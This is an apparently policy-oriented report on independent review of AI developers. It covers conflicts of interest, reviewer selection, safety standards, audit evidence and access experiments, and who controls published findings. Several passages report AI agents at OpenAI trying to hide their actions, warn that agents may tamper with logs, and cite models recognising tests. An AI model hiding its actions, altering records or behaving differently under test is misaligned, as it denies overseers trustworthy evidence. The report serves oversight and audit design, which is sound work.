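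Public funding can create conflicts of interest too. METR's supporters include Britain's AI Security Institute, and a small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office, so it would be an awkward choice for a team reviewing either body. In a small field, one organisation can have ties to developers, government and other potential reviewers. Epoch AI, a research organisation, lists Anthropic, xAI, METR and the British science ministry in *Support us* among those it has worked for or with.

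METR accepts free tokens, the units in which developers measure and charge for use of their models. It says it makes "significant" use of them for research and engineering as well as evaluations. According to Barnes, several developers have provided continuing free access even when METR wasn't evaluating anything for them. This is payment in kind, which a developer could withdraw after an unwelcome report. It would be better for the host to supply a fixed quantity of tokens for the review, which it could not later reduce, and for a central fund to pay the normal price for all other use.

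Unlike METR, Apollo Research generally charges a market rate. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators need fair pay if the field is to mature. Apollo refuses work if the fee depends on the result, and it turns down separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. These rules prevent a developer from paying for a particular conclusion, but they can't remove the evaluator's hope of another contract.

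Anthropic is paying directly for its embedded evaluators, who come from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business. It said it was doing so because the work is urgent, and that in the long term the money should come from "pooled or government sources". A pooled fund would make evaluators' fees independent of their reports if every large developer had to contribute. Each developer's contribution could depend on its AI spending, so that a harsh report would not change it. If developers could leave the fund at will, its managers would soon have the same reason to avoid offending them that individual evaluators have now.

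### Past employers, future employers and rivals

Andrew Freedman of Fathom told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Many are small, and METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff. Ties to developers are hard to avoid in such a small field. METR has disclosed that it works out of a research centre that hosts some AI company staff, and that people on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with company employees. METR says it weighs "required skills and potential bias" under its recent conflict-of-interest policy.

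A former employee may go easy on old friends, but may also know which records to ask for. Shares are a clearer problem and easier to solve, since the reviewer can sell them or stay out of the review. The prospect of a future job is harder to deal with because a reviewer can keep quiet about wanting one. Barnes has described AI companies' pay as "skyrocketing" and said it makes recruitment harder for METR. The waiting period that Brundage and colleagues propose would help, but at current salaries some good candidates would refuse to take part unless the secretariat paid them for the restriction.

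Another rule could ban reviewers from working for two competing developers at once, which would reassure companies that worry about their secrets. But an evaluator with only one client would depend on that client completely, and nobody could compare companies as METR did in its report on four of them. METR has piloted risk assessments with five developers, which makes it less dependent on the goodwill of any one. A narrower rule could bar any one person from seeing unreleased work at two rivals within, say, six months, and require their employer to keep a separate team for each company. Only the larger evaluators would have enough staff for this.

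Each of these rules seems reasonable alone, but together they can leave too few people. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a secretariat needs 12 reviewers for a visit to a large developer and can find 40 qualified experts. It excludes 22 for ties to developers, 6 more for being nationals of the host's country (as the IAEA would), and 4 for currently working with a rival. Only 8 experts remain for the 12 places.

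Suppose that of the 22 people with ties to the company, 10 are former employees who left more than two years ago and own no shares, 3 have employers that receive free tokens, 4 have a partner or close friend at the company, and 5 still hold shares. The secretariat could relax its rules in several ways.

| Approach | Whom the secretariat readmits | Experts available | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
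| Strict exclusion | Nobody | 8 | Four empty seats and missing skills |
| Disclosure | The 10 former employees and the 3 whose employers receive tokens | 21 | Readers learn about the ties but can't tell whether they affected the findings |
| Partial recusal | The 4 who work with a rival, but only for topics without trade secrets | 12 | Nobody is in reserve, and only eight people can examine the most sensitive evidence |
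| Mixed team | 4 of the former employees, as a minority | 12 | The four may dominate technical discussions because they know the most |

Disclosure keeps the most people eligible, and the secretariat may need them all. If half of the 21 were busy on the dates of the visit, it would still not have enough reviewers. Recusal adds reviewers only when they step aside from just part of the review. Apollo's rule, for example, doesn't add any, because it keeps a person with a financial interest in the host out of the whole evaluation.

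The mixed team seems the best compromise for a host with unusual technology. The secretariat could choose the leader from the eight people without ties and keep former employees from reviewing their old departments. The eight could also settle any disagreements about findings. A smaller team would also help. FATF reviews whole countries with five or six assessors, and the secretariat could fill a team of that size from the eight under the strict rules, if they had the right mix of skills.

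### Selection by host, secretariat, regulator or lot

A host can choose reviewers quickly and knows which skills its systems call for, but it also knows which reviewers have been gentle with other companies. Licensing is a popular remedy. In September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed one bill that sets up a framework for independent verification organisations and another that creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to CNBC. Freedman, whose organisation helped to draft the FRONTIER Act, argues that without government oversight evaluators could "start rubber-stamping stuff" to keep developers happy. But Gujarat's auditors also had licences, which the regulator could take away. Licensing keeps out people who lack the skills, but a host that can choose among licence holders can still look for the most lenient.

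A secretariat is better placed to choose reviewers, because it can remember who wrote careful reports and who missed obvious problems. FATF's secretariat gives the host almost no say, while the IAEA consults the host. However, a secretariat's staff may keep picking people they know. If the secretariat relies on hosts for invitations, it may also avoid reviewers whom they dislike.

A regulator can appoint reviewers whom the host would reject, as the European Commission now can for AI models. But a regulator may have its own reasons to want a particular result, such as protecting a national champion or justifying a decision it has already announced. It also can't choose the team when it is the host.

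With a lottery, nobody can reward a lenient reviewer with the next assignment. The evidence for lotteries comes almost entirely from Gujarat, where the conditions were favourable. Audits there were fairly uniform, so one certified auditor could replace another, and more auditors volunteered than the trial needed, probably because it paid well. A lottery is useless when 8 people are available for 12 seats. Even with 21 available, it might produce a team of 12 in which nobody understood computer security.

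The secretariat could prevent this by drawing separately from each specialty, for example three people who test models, three who know security and two who have investigated accidents. It would decide in advance who was qualified and pay everyone the same rate from the pooled fund. An AI company would still need a way to keep out anyone who posed a real security risk. OpenAI can currently reject the staff that Transluce proposes. Under a lottery, the host could instead give its reasons to the secretariat, which would decide whether to draw another name and publish the number of objections.

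## What standard reviewers apply and what evidence they see

Without a written standard, a review team can lose an argument with the host even if the team was chosen by lottery and paid from a common fund. Suppose the team writes that a developer is too slow to look at alarms about its AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). The developer can reply that this is the reviewers' opinion and that its engineers disagree. But if a written requirement gives staff one hour to look at a serious alarm, and the records show an average of nine hours, the developer has to dispute either the records or the requirement.

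A written standard is less useful when its wording is vague. If it requires an "appropriate" response time, the reviewers and the host can only exchange opinions about what is appropriate, as they would without a written standard.

### Four candidates for AI

In the European Union, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing its Code of Practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria for risk management (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). A reviewer could therefore fault a company's framework for leaving out something the criteria require, even if the company follows the framework fully. The Code also calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access, but it doesn't explain what that means in practice.

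ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI systems. A reviewer who applies it can conclude that a company has an orderly way of assigning responsibility and correcting mistakes. But Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, point out that the standard mainly addresses narrow AI, which does one kind of task, and that such standards largely predate general-purpose models. A company could meet the standard without anyone having asked whether its newest model would help someone build a weapon.

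The AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends that organisations specify why they are developing a system, who has a stake in it and which settings matter. A reviewer using it could find that a company had never written down what an agent was for. With a general-purpose model, the unintended uses matter at least as much as the intended ones, and Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. The framework gives a review team good questions but few criteria for deciding that an organisation has failed.

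Developers' own safety frameworks are more specific. In them, a company describes which dangerous capabilities it looks for and what it will do if it finds them, so a reviewer can conclude that the company broke a promise. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish such frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a framework, though according to Stelling and colleagues, what counts as a violation is still legally unclear.

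A team reviewing an AI company could use two of these together. It would first check whether the company kept its own promises, and then use the European criteria to judge whether those promises cover enough. None of the four fits a public testing institute well, because all are mainly about organisations that build or use AI.

### What the developers' frameworks promise

Stelling and colleagues, who were at the nonprofit SaferAI, graded the frameworks of 12 companies in December 2025. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it organises its decisions. For each company on each criterion, the graders published a score, the passage it rested on, their reasoning and a suggested improvement, so a company that disagrees can find the specific judgment it disputes.

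Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent. A company that matched the best practice among its competitors on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so companies could close much of the gap without new research. The gap was widest in governance, where the best practices together would have earned 75 percent and the median company got 20. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero. Outside reviewers at a company that scored zero on internal audit might first have to do the routine checks that an internal audit department does elsewhere.

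The wording also makes the frameworks hard to audit. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development. A company that says it "may consider" a step complies even if it never considers it, so a reviewer could not show a breach. Several companies also measure risk relative to their competitors, so each could relax its safeguards because another had done so, and all would still comply.

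The graders acknowledge that the scores have limits. They graded documents, and a company may do more or less than it puts in writing. They mostly recorded whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and scoring involved judgment. They also took their benchmark from an earlier paper led by Siméon Campos, one of the graders, so SaferAI measured companies against a standard its own staff had helped write. This doesn't make the scores wrong, but a developer could fairly question why one criterion carries more weight than another.

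Frameworks also change. Stelling and colleagues found revisions that weakened commitments or made them less specific without a clear justification. They note that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible update from a weakening of commitments unless the company publishes a log of changes. A review team should therefore agree with the host at the start which version applies, and treat any later change as part of the evidence. Otherwise, before the team arrives, a company could delete a commitment it had broken.

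Anthropic now also publishes Risk Reports, so reviewers can test the company's conclusions as well as its promises. METR reviewed the section on automated AI research in the February 2026 report and two sections of the August report.

### Following a procedure and accepting a risk

A reviewer needs a company's procedure and records to check whether the company followed the procedure, but needs much more evidence to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

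To meet the graders' benchmark, a company must first state its risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept, as the likelihood and severity of a harm. It must then set pairs of thresholds. Each pair has one threshold for danger, such as a model's success rate at breaking into a simulated network, and one for protection, such as the share of attempted break-ins that a monitor catches. If the model reaches the danger threshold, the company must reach the protection threshold or stop. Finally, the company must explain why reaching the protection threshold keeps the risk within its tolerance.

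In a hypothetical case, a company promises that its monitor will catch 99 percent of attempted break-ins by its own agents. Reviewers test the monitor and measure 99.2 percent, so the company has kept its promise. But if the agents make 10,000 attempts in a year, about 80 get through. Whether that is acceptable depends on what an agent can do once it has broken in and how much harm the company was prepared to tolerate.

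All 12 companies scored below 25 percent on defining their risk tolerance, and many of their thresholds used words such as "severe" without any measurable condition. Reviewers could set their own tolerance, but the host could again dismiss the finding as opinion. They would do better to report the 80 break-ins, with the uncertainty in that figure, and let a legislature or regulator decide how many are too many. Under the FRONTIER Act, the reviewers themselves would have to weigh catastrophic risks against benefits.

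### Six kinds of evidence

How much a team can conclude also depends on the evidence it sees. For example, if a company claims to monitor all its agents, each kind of evidence can help the team judge that claim.

The team starts with documents, which it can read before the visit, as nuclear reviewers read a self-assessment. The written policy shows that managers intended to monitor all agents, and the minutes of a meeting might show that they allowed an exception. But these documents describe only what people planned or chose to record.

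Reviewers can learn things from interviews that nobody wrote down, for example that one team switched off a monitor because it slowed their work. They then need records to check the account against.

Reviewers can start with logs, the automatic records of what each agent did. If the log of agent activity lists 50,000 tasks in March and the monitor's log lists 46,000, someone has to explain the other 4,000. But logs are less reliable now that agents, as well as people, can tamper with them. OpenAI's agents tried to hide what they had done in the summer of 2026, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), a report by NPR. METR argued in October that companies should protect the tools that record what AI systems do as carefully as any other part of their security. A team that relies on logs should first ask whether the agents could have changed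 them.

With the source code, reviewers can see whether an agent could start without the monitor. Logs show only what happened, so a month of logs with no problems is much more reassuring when the code also makes an unmonitored start impossible.

Saved checkpoints let the team study how a model behaved at the time of an incident, even if the company has since retrained it. When METR studied agents used inside four developers in early 2026, each company gave it access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a task. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outsiders also need to examine and alter a model's internal calculations, because a model's text may not show that it has recognised a test.

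Of the evidence reviewers use, their own experiments demand the most from the host. Reviewers can test a monitor by running an agent that misbehaves on purpose and seeing whether anyone notices. In early 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's systems for monitoring and securing its internal agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Documents and interviews would probably not have revealed them, because the people who wrote the documents did not know about them.

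After an incident, a review team needs several kinds of evidence. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, METR proposes investigating incidents by reading transcripts of what the agents did, interviewing employees and studying the training that might have encouraged the behaviour. The investigation of the attack on Hugging Face had less evidence to draw on. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) note in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance, and that they could not put questions to the main model involved.

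### How much access an audit needs

Developers and evaluators usually argue about how deeply outsiders may look into a model. Goyal, Cen and Ho tested how much this depth of access matters compared with two other things an auditor might ask for, data (the number of questions the auditor can put to the model) and compute (measured by the size of the auditor's own analysis program).

In their set-up, an auditor wants to estimate a property ψ of a model. The auditor collects information S and feeds it to a small neural network h, trained on examples with known answers, which produces an estimate h(S). The researchers repeated this for many combinations of access, data and compute, r = (ℓ, n, p), and recorded the best score P(r) for each. Combinations with the same score form a curve. If a curve includes one combination with more access and less data than another, the auditor can substitute one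 resource for the other. The results are measured rather than proved, and P(r) is a lower limit because a better method might score higher with the same resources.

The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. If a lending model approves 70 percent of one group and 55 percent of another, the gap is 0.15. Across 1,650 small models, a larger network cut the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, and asking more questions cut it by 0.04 to 0.10 for the larger networks. Seeing inside the model cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap depends on the model's outputs, which an auditor can measure from outside by asking enough questions.

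The second task was to catch a developer who cheats by answering an auditor's question with the model's response to a different question. The researchers measured the chance that the network rates a randomly chosen fake answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. An auditor who saw only the model's final answers scored about 0.5, however much data or compute they had. On average, also seeing the raw score behind each answer added 0.08, seeing the layer of calculations nearest the output added another 0.06, and seeing the layer nearest the input added another 0.05. A developer can easily swap one answer for another, but would find it harder to fake all the calculations that lead to an answer.

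The third task was to tell when a language model was lying. It used four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Access to the layer nearest the output raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. An auditor with 100 transcripts and access to that one layer scored 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 scored by an auditor with 3,000 transcripts and no access to the model's internals. An auditor with 3,000 transcripts and access to that layer scored 0.98.

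Goyal and colleagues conclude that rules for audits should specify access, data and compute together, according to the purpose of the audit. A team checking a model for bias could accept less access in return for more questions. A team that suspects the company of feeding it selected answers should not make that trade, because in that task no number of questions made up for a lack of access. However, the first two tasks used very small models, and the experiments did not measure the value of logs, internal documents or training data, which are much of what an embedded assessor is there to examine.

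### Whether reviewers can give a verdict yet

The lie detectors did much worse on kinds of lies that were not in their training data. With the most data and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For one kind, in which a model under pressure gives a different answer from its usual one, the detectors for two of the models did no better than guessing. Giving a detector more data or access sometimes made it worse at recognising new kinds of lies, perhaps because it had learned the peculiarities of the kinds it was trained on.

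An auditor who had tested such a detector on familiar lies would have had good reason to trust it, and might have passed a dangerous model. This is the main argument against letting reviewers issue a pass or fail. A pass encourages customers and regulators to stop asking questions, and the methods behind it may not deserve that confidence. Ziosi and colleagues write that rapid technological change has prevented a stable scientific consensus on how to manage the risks of advanced AI. Evaluators have long been wary of acting as auditors. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR wrote that nobody should regard its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as audits. It said its top priority was developing the science of evaluation, and that it did not need to be an auditor to do that.

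The argument is strong for questions about what a model might do in new circumstances, but much weaker for questions about what the company did. Reviewers don't need a mature science to establish that a monitor was off for two weeks or that nobody answered an alarm. A company could also cite immature science for years as a reason to avoid any judgment.

A team could mark each of the developer's claims as confirmed, contradicted or unresolved instead of giving a single overall verdict. Apollo's proposal to test a developer's safety claims one by one would suit this. If half of the claims about loss of control were unresolved, a regulator could decide that the company should not release the model until it had better evidence. That would give the developer a reason to pay for better science.

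### When the host picks the evidence

A review team with broad access can still be misled if the host chooses which evidence the team sees. In selective disclosure, the host supplies only true information but omits whatever would change the conclusion. For example, a company might provide 150 complete, unedited logs that it selected because they showed no problems.

Random sampling is the simplest remedy. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 2 percent of a company's agent tasks ran without a monitor. If reviewers pick 150 tasks at random, they have a 95 percent chance of including at least one unmonitored task, whereas the chance can be zero if the company picks them. But random sampling is poor at finding rare events. If only one task in 10,000 was unmonitored, a sample of 150 would have less than a 2 percent chance of including one, and reviewers would need about 30,000 tasks for a 95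 percent chance. In such cases, they have to search the full records for warning signs instead.

A random sample also can't include anything missing from the list it is drawn from, and a company could leave a whole training run off that list. Reviewers can check the list against records the company kept for another purpose. For example, every training run uses expensive chips, so the records of who used the chips should account for every run.

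Unannounced requests make it harder for the company to prepare the evidence in advance. The review team might ask in the morning for all the alarms from a date it has just chosen, and expect them that afternoon. The company may have good reasons for some delay, such as removing customers' data, so the terms of the review should set a time limit. They should also forbid the company to delete any logs from the period under review.

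Interviews need similar rules. If reviewers choose names from the staff list and speak to people without their managers present, the company can't send only its most loyal or best-rehearsed employees. Interviewing more people than necessary also helps, because a manager who sees a critical remark in a report will find it harder to guess the source among 40 people than among 4.

With employee-like access, reviewers make fewer requests, so the company learns less about what they are looking for. Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had begun to give a METR team such access. The six researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Evaluators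 at the two lower levels of Anthropic's three-level system get less information. METR may not see what Anthropic keeps from its own risk assessors, but it still sees far more than outsiders usually do.

Six people can't read everything a large developer produces, though. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs expects the METR team to spend most of its capacity just keeping up, according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He also thinks press releases will never mention the material that nobody has time to review. This is another reason for even a well-connected team to draw part of its sample at random, instead of following the topics that colleagues at the company find interesting.

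### The dismissals at OpenAI

Interviews without managers present are of little use if employees think they could lose their jobs for speaking. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around the beginning of October 2026. Balesni and Korbak linked their dismissals to their contact with outside evaluators.

Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. According to KJZZ, Balesni wrote that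 OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, and denied ever sharing any.

OpenAI denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns. In a statement of 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It also said it had uncovered a significant breach of trust beyond what the three researchers described in their open letter, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

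OpenAI and the three safety researchers it fired may disagree less about what happened than about whether it was allowed. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which people familiar with the matter said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. Mowshowitz writes that most people outside the company who discussed the case believed the researchers. But these people had not seen the findings of OpenAI's investigation, and OpenAI has not published evidence that would let anyone else decide.

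According to CNBC, Balesni also wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. He is a party to the dispute, but an employee who doesn't know what the three did wrong can't know how to avoid doing the same. OpenAI says many of its researchers already work productively with outside safety organisations. According to UA.News, Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks.

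Encouragement would be more convincing if written rules backed it. Before a review starts, the host and the secretariat could agree on what employees may tell the team and publish the list inside the company. If the host later wanted to dismiss someone over contact with reviewers, it would first have to give the secretariat its reasons and evidence in confidence. This requirement would also have helped OpenAI if its account is accurate, because someone outside the company could have confirmed it.

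## Who has the last word on the findings

Even a review team that has chosen its own evidence has to show the host a draft, and arguments over wording start at that stage. The host usually has some say over the final text. Readers benefit when the host corrects a wrong date, but if it removes a chapter, they are left worse informed than they realise.

### Five powers, and the host's case for each

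A host may have the power to correct facts, contest a finding, refuse a recommendation, redact a passage or block publication. The arguments for these powers differ a good deal, though people often call them all "editorial control".

Hosts have the strongest case for changing findings when they are correcting facts. Visiting reviewers make mistakes because they work quickly, sometimes through interpreters, in an organisation that is new to them, and one wrong figure can discredit the sound findings around it. The host should supply a record as evidence for each correction, and the team should decide whether the record supports it.

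A host contests a finding when it accepts the facts but thinks the team has drawn the wrong conclusion from them. The host may be right. A regulator that monitors small sites remotely might look negligent to reviewers who visit every site in their own countries. The team should therefore listen to the host's argument, but it doesn't have to agree. Tired reviewers may give in to a host that keeps arguing.

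The argument for letting a host refuse a recommendation is that the host is responsible for the outcome. A government has to pay for its regulator and answer to the public if the regulator fails, while the reviewers leave after two weeks. The government may also know that two recommendations compete for the same money. The argument is weaker for an AI company, which would pay to follow the advice, while outsiders could suffer much of the harm if it didn't. Still, a refusal does little damage to the report if the recommendation stays in the published version and the host has to explain its decision.

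Security and trade secrets are the main reasons for redaction. A detailed account of a gap in a company's monitoring could help an attacker before engineers have closed it. A competitor might also work out a valuable training method from a few pages of a model's reasoning. Unfortunately, readers may need the information that is withheld. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what AI developers regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with information relevant to judging a model's risk, leading to arguments and redactions.

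Hosts that want to block publication altogether can argue that staff speak more freely when the report may stay private, and that some hosts would never invite a team if they couldn't block its report. The second argument applies only while reviews are voluntary. A host may also need time to fix a security weakness or let a criminal investigation finish, but this justifies only a delay with an end date, and rarely for the whole report.

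### What the nuclear rules allow

Under the IAEA's guidelines for reviews of nuclear regulators, the host may correct facts in the draft, but the team decides the conclusions. The recommendations are supposed to be final before the host comments.

The host can comment again for an agreed period after the mission. Its liaison officer collects comments from every organisation that took part and sends them to the IAEA coordinator as one set. The comments may address only factual correctness, not the recommendations and suggestions. The coordinator and the team leader assess them and aim to issue the final report, with the leader's approval, within two months.

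In practice the host has some room to argue about more than facts. The leader is supposed to ensure that recommendations to the government are "realistically achievable". A finance ministry that dislikes a recommendation can reply that there is no money for it, and the leader then has to decide whether this is a real obstacle or a preference. The model timetable also sets aside the second Thursday morning for discussing findings with the host, if necessary, two days after the host receives recommendations that are supposed to be final. The leader can use those three hours to explain the team's reasoning, but may be tempted to bargain to keep the next day's exit meeting friendly.

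The guidelines are also inconsistent about approval. At the exit meeting, the team leader tells the host that the report needs "subsequent approval by both the host and the IAEA" before it becomes final. Read literally, this gives the host a veto. But the later section on the final report mentions approval only by the team leader and limits the host to factual comments. The host's approval probably means confirmation that it has checked the facts. Even so, a government could quote the exit-meeting statement to delay an awkward report. The IAEA could easily remove the ambiguity by calling this step a factual check.

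The host can ignore a recommendation, but reviewers may discover this if it requests a follow-up mission. They then class each recommendation as open, closed, or closed because they are confident that work under way will finish in time. They judge the host by the safety standards that applied at the first mission, so a stricter standard issued since then doesn't count against it.

At first, only the host, the team and the relevant IAEA staff receive the final report, and for 90 days the host decides who else may see it. The IAEA encourages hosts to publish. If the host hasn't published the report within 90 days of the letter that accompanied it, the IAEA makes it public, unless the host specifically asks to keep it restricted.

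A host can therefore block publication, but it has to ask. The rule doesn't require a reason, so this is a modest obstacle. Still, a report can't stay private through inaction alone, and an official who asked to withhold one might later have to defend the request in parliament. The host also can't easily hide that the review took place. An IAEA press officer prepares a release from the report's executive summary, and the agency posts it on its website after the exit meeting, so outsiders can then ask for the rest of the report.

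The nuclear rules handle redaction better than publication. The host can make its case, but the IAEA coordinator, who is outside the host, decides which parts of the report, if any, need to go into a confidential annex.

Some hosts publish more than the rules require. After a follow-up mission in January 2024, the British government put online both the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Follow-up Mission to the United Kingdom* (2024) and its own reply, *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Follow up mission 2024*. A separate reply lets a host disagree without changing the reviewers' text.

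### Settling publication before anyone knows the findings

The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) reviews countries' plans for radioactive waste at their request. By 2011 it had organised more than 15 reviews of national studies on the safety of burying waste deep underground, according to its *International Peer Reviews in the Field of Radioactive Waste* (2011). Its *International Peer Reviews for Radioactive Waste Management* (2005) sets out how these reviews work, and the host has much less contact with the draft than in an IAEA mission.

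The team sends the host between 150 and 450 written questions in one or two batches, and the host typically has three to four weeks to answer each batch. A one-week workshop follows. The host's experts can attend some sessions, but the reviewers meet in private to agree on their position and start drafting. At the end, the chairperson gives the host an oral summary, which doesn't bind the team. The reviewers exchange drafts only among themselves. Once the chairperson considers the text a final draft, the host sees it for the first time and checks it for factual errors. If the host finds any, the chairperson and the secretariat decide what to do about them, usually with the rest of the team.

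An NEA review has no fixed end date. It finishes when most of the team's members are satisfied with the report, so a host can't win an argument by waiting for a deadline, and a single reviewer can't hold up the report. A review could run long, although the NEA expects most to take six to eight months.

The NEA's rules are weaker on disclosing changes. Whether the report notes the changes the team made after the host's check depends on how important they are. A reader who suspects pressure from the host has no way to compare the versions. Listing every factual change in an appendix would take little effort.

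The NEA's best rule for readers is that the host and the NEA decide on publication in the terms of reference, before the experts have found anything. The NEA later gives the host the final report as a document for unrestricted distribution. Under the IAEA's rules, by contrast, a government can read the report first and then decide whether to keep it restricted. A host that has to choose in advance doesn't know whether it will be hiding criticism or praise. If it insists on secrecy, potential reviewers can consider this before they agree to join.

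Even so, agreeing to publication is unusually easy for the NEA's hosts, who can expect only advice from friendly experts. They pay the full cost of the review, including compensation for the secretariat's time, and the NEA says its reviews are not meant to approve or disapprove a national programme. It also attributes much of the reviews' success to the trust among its similar member countries. Agreeing to publication would be much harder for an AI company that expects a report on a serious incident, with competitors and lawyers among the readers.

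### Refusing a recommendation without deleting it

The United Nations reviews human rights differently, through the Universal Periodic Review. The 47-member Human Rights Council organises a review of every UN member about once every five years. Each review draws on the state's own report, a compilation of information from UN bodies, and a summary of submissions from others, such as human rights organisations. In a session lasting a few hours, delegates from any UN member can question the state and make recommendations. Three states chosen by lot, known as the troika, help the secretariat prepare the report on the review.

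The state under review then tells the Council which recommendations it supports. It "notes" the others, which in practice means that it does not accept them, and it can add its reasons. All the recommendations stay in the public record under the names of the states that made them, so a government can refuse a recommendation to abolish the death penalty but can't have it removed.

States support most of the recommendations they receive, but a state's overall acceptance rate can be high even when it rejects most of those that would require it to do something new. In a hypothetical case, a state receives 200 recommendations, 120 to "continue" or "consider" something and 80 to make a specific change in the law. It accepts all 120 of the vague ones and 30 of the specific ones, so its acceptance rate is 75 percent overall but 37.5 percent for the specific ones. Governments that want good relations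 with the state can raise its overall rate by making recommendations that require little of it.

The method also has no review team like those used for nuclear safety, which visit a country for two weeks, agree on the facts and sign a common conclusion. Each delegation proposes whatever its government wants, whether or not the evidence supports it. An AI scheme could copy how the Council records the host's answers without copying how it produces recommendations. The report would show next to each recommendation whether the host accepted it and, if not, why.

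### Who settles a disagreement

None of these schemes provides a formal mediator, someone with no stake in the outcome who could help the host and the team when they can't agree on the wording. The IAEA expects the team leader to take the lead in resolving issues, with support from the coordinator, and its detailed list of mission roles doesn't include anyone neutral. At the NEA, the chairperson and the secretariat decide what to change. FATF comes closest, since a co-chair of its working group usually attends the meeting on disputed ratings.

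This may be because the existing arrangements work well enough for cooperative hosts. Disputes over AI are likely to be more bitter, because a few words about a model's training can be worth a lot of money to a competitor. Any of three people could try to settle such disputes.

The team leader knows the evidence best and can act the same day, but would be defending the team's own draft. The secretariat knows how earlier teams handled similar disputes, so it can help keep reports consistent, but it may be too willing to please the host if it depends on invitations. An outsider, such as a retired judge with a technical adviser, would have neither problem but would need time to understand the case and permission to read confidential material. The host and the secretariat could name this person in the terms of reference and arrange the clearance then, so that a mediator is ready before any dispute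 begins.

The mediator's job would need limits. The two sides could bring the mediator disagreements over whether a record proves a correction, whether the evidence supports a particular word, or whether a passage reveals a trade secret. They shouldn't bring disputes over whether a finding is embarrassing, and they would have little reason to bring disputes over recommendations, which the host can refuse anyway. The mediator should only propose wording for findings, because a mediator who could impose it would have the last word without having interviewed anyone.

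Redactions are a partial exception because readers can't judge a passage they can't see. The host has an interest in calling embarrassing material secret, while the team has an interest in keeping its best evidence in the report. A binding decision by the mediator would be fairer than leaving the choice to either side.

Deadlines matter because delay usually helps the host. An AI company may replace the model during a long dispute and then call the finding out of date. The nuclear timetable's single morning for discussion is probably too short for a dispute about trade secrets, and FATF's minimum of 29 weeks is far too long. Ten working days would be enough for a mediator to read the disputed passages, hear both sides and propose a text.

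The terms of reference should also state what the team will print if mediation fails. The simplest rule is to print the team's finding, followed by the host's objection in its own words, up to an agreed length. The host then cannot block a finding by refusing to compromise. If material is redacted, the report could mark the gap, give the type of reason (such as security or personal data), and say whether the team thinks the missing material affects its conclusions. Without such a rule, the easiest compromise is to leave out the disputed finding, and nobody outside would know it had existed.

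### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face incident by METR and Redwood Research shows how a host can affect a report without dictating any of it. OpenAI invited three researchers to study its agents, and their account appears in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published on 26 August 2026.

OpenAI chose the period the researchers could examine, 26 June to 13 July. The agreed scope left out the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach, and the quality of the company's own investigation and planned repairs. A company would most fear criticism on these subjects, although three people could hardly have covered them all in the time available.

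The reviewers' first visit lasted two days at the end of July. On this visit and the next, they worked mainly with about 285 transcripts of agents' activity, which OpenAI had compiled by searching for signs of the intrusion. Transcripts selected this way can show what the intruders did, but they are a poor guide to how many agents were involved or what the other agents were doing.

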